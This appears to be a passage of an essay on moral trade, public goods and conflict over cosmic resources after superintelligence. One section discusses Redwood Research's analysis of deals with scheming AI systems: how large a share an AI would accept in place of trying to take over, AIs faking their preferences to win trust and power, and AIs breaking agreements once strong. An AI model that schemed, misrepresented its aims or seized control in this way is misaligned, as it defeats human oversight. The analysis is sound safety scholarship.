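Such statements are weak evidence, because governments and companies have other reasons to want to win. A US executive order of January 2025 made global dominance in AI a national policy to promote "human flourishing, economic competitiveness, and national security". Roussel and colleagues quote the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, which objected that a pause would "hand an enormous advantage to China". That objection could reflect worry about Chinese values, Chinese weapons or lost sales. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable, but fear of attack would be enough to explain that choice.

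Calls for restraint are also ambiguous. Fudenberg and Koh report that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for slowing AI development so that safety research could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon expressed support. Their public statements suggest that none of them considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. But in Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies that care only about profit would also want to slow down if the risk were high enough. Critics have also warned that government intervention could mainly protect the leading companies.

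Telling these motives apart would require seeing what happens when an actor gets part of what it says it wants. The table gives the expected effect on an actor with only one of these motives.

| What the actor gets | Security motive | Commercial motive | Universe-wide preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable protection from its rival | Competes less | Little change | Little change |
| A guaranteed share of the rival's profits | Little change | Competes less | Little change |
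| A reliable promise that the rival's AI will follow the actor's values everywhere | Little change, if the rival could still attack | Little change | Competes less |

Negotiations might provide similar evidence. A government worried about its security would ask for inspections and limits on dangerous systems. A government with a universe-wide preference would also make demands about what its rival does in places where the rival threatens nobody, and would give up some security or money to have those demands met. So far there is much more evidence that governments and companies talk about values than that they would make such sacrifices.

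Even this evidence could mislead. A government may care about a rival's values because it thinks dictatorships are more likely to attack, in which case its concern is security. Its motives may also change after it wins. A preference that hardly affects behaviour today could become dominant once its holder is safe and rich, as in the earlier example of comfort and a weak linear concern.

### AI systems as parties

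An AI system could itself have preferences about the universe and compete with people for control. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* considers whether people could offer AI systems that secretly pursue aims their developers did not intend something in return for cooperating. The answer depends partly on whether the AI's preferences are scope-sensitive, meaning that it still cares about getting more of what it values when the amounts are already large.

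Moorhouse illustrates the difference with a hypothetical AI that would control 10,000 units if it took over and 1 unit if it tried and failed. The table shows the smallest certain share it would accept instead of trying to take over.

| AI's chance of taking over | Logarithmic preference | Linear preference |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.1 units | 101 units |
| 30% | 16 units | 3,001 units |
| 70% | 631 units | 7,000 units |

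People could satisfy the logarithmic AI with about 6% of the total even if it would probably win, while the linear AI would want 70%. Both need larger offers if they doubt that people will keep their promise. For example, if each AI has a 30% chance of taking over, thinks there is an even chance that people will keep their promise, and expects 1 unit if they break it, the linear AI needs an offer of about 6,000 units. The logarithmic AI needs about 251, which is sixteen times what it would need if it were sure of the promise, but still only 2.5% of the total.

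Redwood Research gives examples of AIs that might not insist on sole control, including one that cares about its own wellbeing, one that cares about a near-term cause such as animal welfare, and one that wants paperclips but does not care in proportion to their number. The second example depends on the cause staying limited. An AI that wanted better conditions on today's farms might be satisfied with few resources, but one that shared Pavel's wish about every galaxy would not be. Redwood Research guesses that most AIs' aims would be unrelated to human values rather than directly opposed to them, so the main obstacle would be the amount of resources needed to satisfy them. This would not help with an AI that had a threshold preference about what humans do.

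Fearon's problems also apply to deals with AIs. An AI that would be satisfied with few resources might pretend to have linear preferences to get a better offer, and an AI with linear preferences might pretend to be satisfied with few resources so that people would trust it with more power. People also control much of what an AI learns, so it is hard for the AI to know whether their promises are real. Redwood Research considers this the main obstacle to making deals, though it is tentatively optimistic that people can overcome it.

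Redwood Research concentrates on early AIs that have at most about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future. Such an AI can expect its developers to replace it with a more capable system, which may have different aims. Even with linear preferences, it might accept a small share in return for helping people control its successors. A more capable AI that expected its power to grow would have less reason to accept a small share, and if it did, it might break the agreement once it was strong enough to take more.

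## Can trade settle the conflict?

People who dislike how others live could offer them a deal. In one example, Prude and Lewd have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* between them. If each man simply used his rights, Lewd would read it. They could instead sign a contract under which Prude reads the book and Lewd does not. Both prefer the contract, because Prude would rather read the book himself than have Lewd read it, and Lewd would rather have Prude read it than read it himself.

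### A contract about one book

*Lewd and Prude* (2009), a post on the blog Crooked Timber, quotes a version of the story in which the two men make this agreement themselves. Their deal fits an argument by the economist Ronald Coase that people who can bargain freely and at no cost will reach an arrangement that no further bargain could improve for all of them, whoever holds the rights at the start. The rights still determine who pays. If Ruth has the right to eat steak, Pavel must pay her to stop, but if he had the right to forbid it, she would have to pay him for permission.

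Chang reports that several writers thought such contracts answered Sen's paradox. Russell Hardin called Sen "transparently wrong" to describe Prude's reading the book as an illiberal outcome, because the rights to exchange and to make contracts are among the most important liberal rights. Brian Barry objected that Sen's idea of liberalism conflicts with one that lets people choose for themselves with as few constraints as possible. To guarantee that Lewd reads the book, a government would have to stop two willing adults from making a deal that harms nobody else.

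Sen doubted that anyone could enforce the deal. Prude's favourite outcome is that nobody reads the book, so once Lewd has handed it over, Prude can put it in a drawer. That is Lewd's worst outcome, so he will keep the book if he expects it. To enforce the deal, an official would have to make Prude read a book that disgusts him, and perhaps check that he was paying attention.

Chang replies that this makes the trade hard to achieve but not undesirable, a point Sen accepted. The reply is fair if the question is which outcome is best, but it is less helpful to Pavel and Ruth, who need to know whether a deal would hold.

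Sen's other doubt was about motive. Gibbard's solution, in which people waive their rights, always sacrifices those rights when they conflict with meddling preferences. Chang answers that the solution lets an external preference override only the same person's personal preference. Prude's distaste for the book gives way to Prude's own fear for Lewd, not to the neighbours' feelings. This distinguishes a contract from a vote in which sixty objectors overrule ten readers.

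But the two men may not want to trade. Sen pointed out that people may attach some importance to "minding their own business", in which case they may never sign the deal. Chang says that if Lewd refuses on principle, then he does not prefer the deal, and society can let him read the book without overriding a unanimous preference. Sen thought both men might still be happier under the deal, but Chang thinks Lewd is entitled to refuse that happiness.

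In his Nobel lecture, Sen (1999) separated two aspects of liberty: getting what we would choose in our private lives, and being in charge of the choice. A contract leaves both men in charge, but Prude ends up reading a book he would never choose for its own sake. Sen concluded that liberty and unanimity limit each other, and that the balance between them should reflect people's political values as well as their desires. Comparing how strongly people feel would not settle that balance, because a person's claim over their private life depends on its being private.

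The contract also requires each person to care what the other does. Ruth does not care what Pavel eats, so to get her to change her diet, he has to offer something other than a change in his own.

### Paying for a better world

A moral trade is an exchange between people with different moral views that makes the world better according to each of them. The philosopher Toby Ord wrote about such exchanges in *Moral Trade* (2015), and Brian Tomasik has made a similar case for compromise between groups that might otherwise fight over the future. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* gives the example of Annie, who cares a lot about recycling, and Bob, who cares a lot about littering. If Bob starts recycling and Annie stops littering, both think the world has improved. One side can also trade for non-moral reasons, as a shop does when somebody pays it to discount alternatives to animal products.

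The price can be low if the seller cares much less about the item than the buyer does. In their essay, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a multi-millionaire who wants every known Roman coin with a portrait of Julius Caesar. He could buy most of them with a tiny fraction of the world's wealth, because most collectors would rather have his money. He could not get them all, since museums hold some and a few owners would refuse to sell for sentimental reasons.

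A constructed example shows what Pavel might have to pay. Suppose half of the million galaxy owners are like Ruth and half are like Pavel. Each owns 10,000 units, and everyone gets the same logarithmic utility from comfort. A Ruth also gets 0.1 points from eating steak, and a Pavel loses 0.001 points for each galaxy where people eat meat. A Ruth will give up steak for about 2,600 units, roughly a quarter of a galaxy. If every Pavel pays this to one Ruth, each Pavel loses 0.13 points of comfort and gains 500 points because people in half a million galaxies stop eating meat.

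The deal works only if steak matters little to Ruth. If it were worth a full point to her, she would want nine more galaxies in return, and the Pavels have only one each. Abundance gives satiable people less reason to fight, but it also makes them harder to persuade with payment. With logarithmic utility, Ruth's price is a fixed fraction of what she owns, so it rises as she gets richer. If she had the capped utility function described earlier and had already reached the cap, no payment would tempt her.

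Each Pavel also wants the other Pavels to pay. A Pavel who pays one Ruth gains 0.001 points because there is one fewer meat-eating galaxy, but he loses 0.13 points by making the payment.

### Different targets and hybrid uses

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the largest gains from trade when two groups want different parts of the universe. Suppose most people want a utopia by common-sense standards, and the Milky Way is big enough for it. A smaller group wants as much total wellbeing as possible and will take any galaxy it can reach. If the first group takes the Milky Way and the second takes the rest, both get nearly everything they want.

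Groups might also trade because one wants rocky planets to live on and another wants to preserve beautiful regions, or because one wants resources sooner. Some groups may be more willing than others to accept a galaxy that aliens might already occupy. But these trades settle the conflict only if nobody minds what the others do with their part. If the people in the Milky Way were appalled by a universe packed with engineered bliss, the division would give them their own utopia, but most of the universe would still become what they wanted to prevent.

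Another possibility is a hybrid, a single use of resources that serves both views. For example, people who care about bliss and people who care about wisdom could build a society whose members are blissful and wise. Suppose two parties own one galaxy each, and each gets 1 point from putting its own galaxy to its favourite use. If a hybrid achieves a fraction *h* of the maximum on both views, filling both galaxies with it gives each party 2*h* points. Both gain if *h* is above one half, but even a perfect hybrid only doubles each party's points.

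This is one reason MacAskill and Moorhouse expect little from trade between two linear views with different goals. In their Forethought essay on moral public goods, Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor add that a hundredfold gain would need a use of resources that was nearly ideal for a hundred value systems at once, and that such a use would not usually exist.

Advanced technology may make good hybrids harder to find. Today almost everyone agrees that health is good, because it helps with most aims. But once people can pursue an aim very precisely, a life designed for the most pleasure might be unbroken bliss with hardly any preferences. Somebody who thinks a good life consists of satisfying preferences would see little value in that life.

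Views that seem close can also be the hardest to combine. In another of MacAskill and Moorhouse's examples, Annie and Bob both care about worship but believe in different gods, while Claudia cares mainly about the environment. Annie and Claudia can trade, because a community could worship Annie's god and look after its forests. Annie and Bob, like two rival missionaries, can't combine their views this way, because they agree that nobody can worship both gods at once.

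Nosy dislikes make a mediocre hybrid more attractive. In the two-galaxy example, suppose each party also loses *d* points when the other puts its galaxy to its favourite use. Without a deal, each gets 1 − *d*. If *d* is 0.5, both parties prefer a hybrid to no deal when it achieves more than a quarter of the maximum on each view, provided neither dislikes the hybrid itself.

### A good that everyone wants a little

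Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor think people could gain far more by paying for moral public goods, which are things many people want to exist for moral reasons and which benefit all of them whoever pays. In their main example, each of the million galaxy owners can fill a galaxy with simulations of themselves or with a good they all value, perhaps a civilization of happy people. Both preferences are linear. Each owner values a galaxy of the shared good a thousandth as much as a galaxy of their own simulations, and places almost no value on anyone else's simulations.

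If everyone acts alone, each owner gets 1 point. If everyone switches to the shared good, each gets a million times 0.001, or 1,000 points. This doesn't require anyone to become more generous, because each owner gives up one galaxy of simulations and gets a million galaxies of the shared good.

The assumption that owners barely care about each other's private uses does not fit people like Pavel. Suppose instead that each owner loses 0.00001 points for every other galaxy put to private use, a hundred-thousandth of what they gain from their own. There are 999,999 other galaxies, so acting alone now gives each owner 1 − 9.99999, or about −9 points. The table also covers a stronger dislike.

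| Points lost per galaxy in others' private use | Everyone acts alone | Everyone switches | Smallest group that gains by switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,001 owners |
| 0.00001 | about −9 | 1,000 | 991 owners |
| 0.001 | about −999 | 1,000 | 501 owners |

Dislikes therefore increase the gain from an agreement, because people also benefit from what others stop doing. Even without the shared good, owners who each get −9 points by acting alone would do better if they all left their galaxies empty, which would give each of them 0. This is Prude and Lewd's situation on a large scale, since each person would give up a private pleasure to be rid of everyone else's.

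The result changes if some people dislike the shared good. Suppose 10,000 of the million owners hate it as much as the others like it, and nobody minds private uses. If the other 990,000 devote their galaxies to the shared good, each of them gets 990 points, but each objector falls from 1 point to −989. The majority could instead give the objectors extra galaxies for private use. Each objector would need 91 galaxies in total to get back to 1 point, which would leave 90,000 for the shared good. The majority would still get 90 points each instead of 1. But the objectors, who are 1% of the population, would own 91% of the universe, so other owners would have a strong reason to pretend to be objectors.

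The majority could refuse to pay, since each member would only be using their own galaxy. Everyone would have stayed within their rights, and the objectors would be much worse off than without an agreement.

### When values are exactly opposed

Trade cannot benefit both of two camps whose values are exactly opposed, because any gain for one is an equal loss for the other. For example, one camp might want as many galaxies as possible to worship the Sun, and the other as few as possible. No division of territory or hybrid could give one camp more of what it wants without giving the other less.

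Two camps with conflicting preferences about the whole universe can still agree not to fight if both also care about survival or comfort. That agreement would spare them a war, but their aims would conflict as much as before.

Two camps that simply dislike each other's way of life may have more room for a deal. In the two-galaxy example, suppose *d* is 2, so each party hates the other's favourite use twice as much as it loves its own. Both get −1 if each does what it likes at home, and 0 if both leave their galaxies empty. Intense mutual dislike can therefore make restraint worthwhile when milder dislike would not, although an agreement to leave the universe empty is not an attractive result.

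Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor do not think most people's values are directly opposed. This is plausible for everything people want, taken together, but it is less reassuring about the subjects on which they have nosy preferences, such as meat or worship. On those subjects, one side often objects to exactly what the other wants.

### Getting people to pay

In the million-owner model, an owner who switches gives up 1 point and gains only 0.001 from their own galaxy, so they are better off not switching, whatever the others do. Dislikes do not change this, because people dislike what happens in other people's galaxies. These dislikes increase the gain from a general agreement but give no individual more reason to join it.

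One possible solution is an assurance contract, which takes effect only if enough people sign. If everyone must sign, no one can enjoy the good without paying, but a single owner can block the contract out of stubbornness or because its drafter misjudged what that owner wanted. If each of a million owners independently had a 99.999% chance of signing, the chance of all of them signing would be about 0.005%.

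A contract that needs only 90% of people to sign can still take effect if a few refuse, but each person may then refuse in the hope that enough others will sign. Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor model 1,000 people who value a dollar of shared spending as much as a cent spent on themselves. Each signatory pays $1 if the contract takes effect, and everyone gets a benefit worth $9 to them. If everyone signs with the same probability, set so that nobody could do better by changing their decision, the contract takes effect only about a third of the time. With 100 million people who value shared spending only 0.001% as much as spending on themselves, the benefit would be worth $900 to each person, but the contract would almost never take effect.

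A contract could pay its signatories a little if too few people sign, but this wouldn't stop people from hoping that it will succeed without them. Matching people's donations might attract more money, but somebody outside the group has to supply the matching funds.

Technology that let people edit their own minds could create a new way to avoid paying. Someone who expected a contract could stop caring about the shared good, so that nobody would ask them to contribute. Pavel had no reason to edit away his objection to meat-eating when this would not help any animals. But if half a million other Pavels were about to pay for the animals' safety, he could stop caring and keep his money, and the animals would be just as safe. If every Pavel reasoned this way, nobody would pay.

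The contract's organizer could promise to ask everyone who had *ever* cared about the good, and to cancel the deal if they refused. But the organizer would have to make this promise before people edited their minds, and would need a reliable history of everyone's values. Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor suspect that the problem may have no solution.

They are more hopeful about evidential cooperation, in which people treat their own choice as evidence of what similar people will choose elsewhere. In the million-owner model, suppose an owner thinks each of the others is 0.2 percentage points more likely to switch if she does. If she switches, she gives up 1 point but can expect about 2,000 more galaxies of the shared good, worth 2 points to her. Free riding is no longer attractive, because keeping her galaxy for private use would be evidence that others will do the same. But this only works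 for people who think such evidence is a reason to act, and many decision theorists do not.

### The last owner

The need for unanimous agreement is especially hard to avoid when the buyer has a threshold preference. Suppose Pavel's allies care only about ending meat-eating everywhere, and would give as many as 1,000 galaxies for this. A hundred owners still eat meat, and each would stop in return for one galaxy. Any total between 100 and 1,000 galaxies could suit everybody.

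But the first 99 agreements achieve nothing without the last. Once Pavel's allies have made them, the last owner can ask for almost 1,000 galaxies, so every owner has a reason to wait to be last. Pavel's allies could avoid this by handing over galaxies only when all have signed, but each owner could still demand most of the gain. If each asked for 20 galaxies, the total would be 2,000 and there would be no deal.

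If Pavel's allies had a linear preference and valued each conversion at ten galaxies, they could ignore an owner who asked for twenty and lose only a hundredth of what they wanted. The coin collector can also ignore an owner who asks too much, as long as he is content with most of the coins.

Some owners may not sell at any price. Ruth may think it degrading to take money for following somebody else's morality, and Pavel may think it wrong to reward people for stopping something they should never have done. An abolitionist might similarly object that buying slaves' freedom treats the slaveholders as their rightful owners. People who are not involved may also object to the trade, as they do to the sale of kidneys.

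Payment can also spoil what the buyer wanted. A missionary who wants sincere worship doesn't get it from people who kneel for money. Pavel avoids this problem if he cares only about the animals, because an animal is just as safe when its owner spares it for money.

### Keeping a promise after power has shifted

Pavel would be buying a promise to give up meat, which has to last for as long as people live in Ruth's galaxy, whereas a coin collector can take the coins home. If he pays all at once, Ruth could take the payment and later go back to eating meat. Paying in instalments gives her a continuing reason to keep her promise, but his allies might become strong enough to ban meat by force, and then they would have no reason to keep paying.

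MacAskill and Moorhouse are hopeful that superintelligence could make iron-clad contracts possible. They also expect it to make bargaining much easier, since each person could have AI delegates that search for deals. Iron-clad contracts would prevent many ordinary failures of trust, but they would require every party to accept a system of enforcement before anyone was strong enough to do without it, and to trust that no one could later take it over.

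### Threats

Once others know what Pavel dislikes, they can threaten to do more of it. MacAskill and Moorhouse give an example in which Bob cares about animals and Alice does not. Alice can commit to mistreating many animals unless Bob hands over resources. Bob loses whether he complies or refuses, and would have been better off if Alice had never existed. In an ordinary trade, he could refuse and be no worse off than before.

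A threat can be hard to tell from an offer to sell. If Ruth has always eaten steak, she can reasonably ask Pavel to pay her to stop. If she starts raising cattle only because she heard that Pavel pays people to stop, she is extorting him. The two cases look the same from outside, so a buyer who pays every meat-eater to stop may encourage more people to start.

The shared good that lets a large group gain so much by cooperating also lets one owner threaten the others with a large loss while giving up little. Suppose every owner would lose 0.001 points for each galaxy that somebody filled with suffering. An owner who carried out such a threat would give up 1 point of private value, and the others would lose about 1,000 points in total.

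Even a few such threats could do great damage if people care more about preventing bad things than about creating good ones. Suppose people use 99% of the galaxies to produce the shared good, which gives everyone 990 points, and the other 1% to carry out threats. At 0.001 points per galaxy, the threats subtract 10 points from each person's total. If suffering counts a hundred times as heavily, they subtract 1,000 points, which is more than the shared good adds.

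MacAskill and Moorhouse think threats like these could remove most of the value of the future on many moral views, and that preventing them is worth considerable sacrifice. They are not sure that every group would accept a legal system that reliably prevented such threats, or that the system would last. They also say little public writing exists on the subject, partly because learning about threats can make people more likely to use them. Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor accept that a group with shared values is easier to threaten, but doubt that its members would usually end up worse off overall by their own standards. People who care mainly about avoiding suffering might be an exception.

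### Taxes, shared power and early deals

Governments already pay for most public goods by making everyone contribute. Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor think this is also the best approach for moral public goods, and that this is a reason to keep one government, or a fairly small number, after superintelligence. A tax could pay for the happy civilizations that everybody values slightly, or for a common minimum standard like the one described earlier. It could also make every Pavel contribute to a fund that pays Ruths to give up steak.

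They combine taxation with a wide distribution of power. In their more detailed model, ten billion people share $100 trillion. The utility function is the one given earlier, with a square root for basic goods and constant weights for simulations and the shared good. The table shows how the money is spent.

| Who decides | Basic goods | Own simulations | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person owns everything | $400 | almost $100 trillion | $0 |
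| Ten billion people act separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| Ten billion people coordinate | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

A single ruler buys none of the shared good, because a dollar spent on it is worth only a five-billionth as much to them as a dollar spent on their own simulations. When ten billion people coordinate, each dollar someone gives up brings ten billion dollars of shared spending, which is enough to outweigh their preference for simulations. Coordination among fewer than five billion people would not be enough. By the model's formula, coordination among ten billion raises each person's utility from 260 to 505.

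Different preferences can reverse this result. Suppose there are 1,000 units of resources, and each person wants one unit of private goods and no more, but also has a weak linear concern for the shared good. A single ruler would spend one unit on private goods and 999 on the shared good. A hundred people would first spend one unit each on themselves, leaving at most 900 for the shared good. If people instead give a fixed fraction of their wealth to moral causes whatever the price, as many seem to do now, coordination does not change how much they spend.

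People may also prefer to cooperate within a smaller group. Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor imagine a nationalist who values benefits to the nation a hundred times as much as the good that all humanity shares. This person would rather coordinate with a billion fellow nationals than with ten billion people worldwide. If foreigners hate the nation's project, better coordination could make the conflict worse.

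Taxation avoids hold-outs because it does not require anyone's consent. But it can force people to pay for things they oppose. If voters chose a shared good that included cattle farming, Pavel would have to help fund it. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that a majority could ban activities it does not particularly value, even if they matter enormously to a minority. A government that can collect Pavel's contribution to the Ruths' fund could also ban steak without paying the Ruths anything.

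The timing of a deal matters too. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that people who want comfort and have only a weak linear concern might settle now for guaranteed comfort. Once they are rich, they already have comfort, and only the linear concern is left, which is much harder to satisfy. Moorhouse also argues that the United States and China should agree before they know who is ahead. But an early agreement can lock in a mistake, and MacAskill and Moorhouse count early lock-in among the things that could prevent a very good future.

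An early deal would also be easier to make than to keep. Suppose Ruth has a 1% chance of ever owning a galaxy, and Pavel asks her to promise that nobody will eat meat there. Steak would be worth 0.1 points to her if she got the galaxy, so by promising she loses 0.001 points on average. She would accept about 0.23% of her present wealth in return. If she does get the galaxy, she will lose the full 0.1 points by keeping the promise, and she will have long since spent the money.
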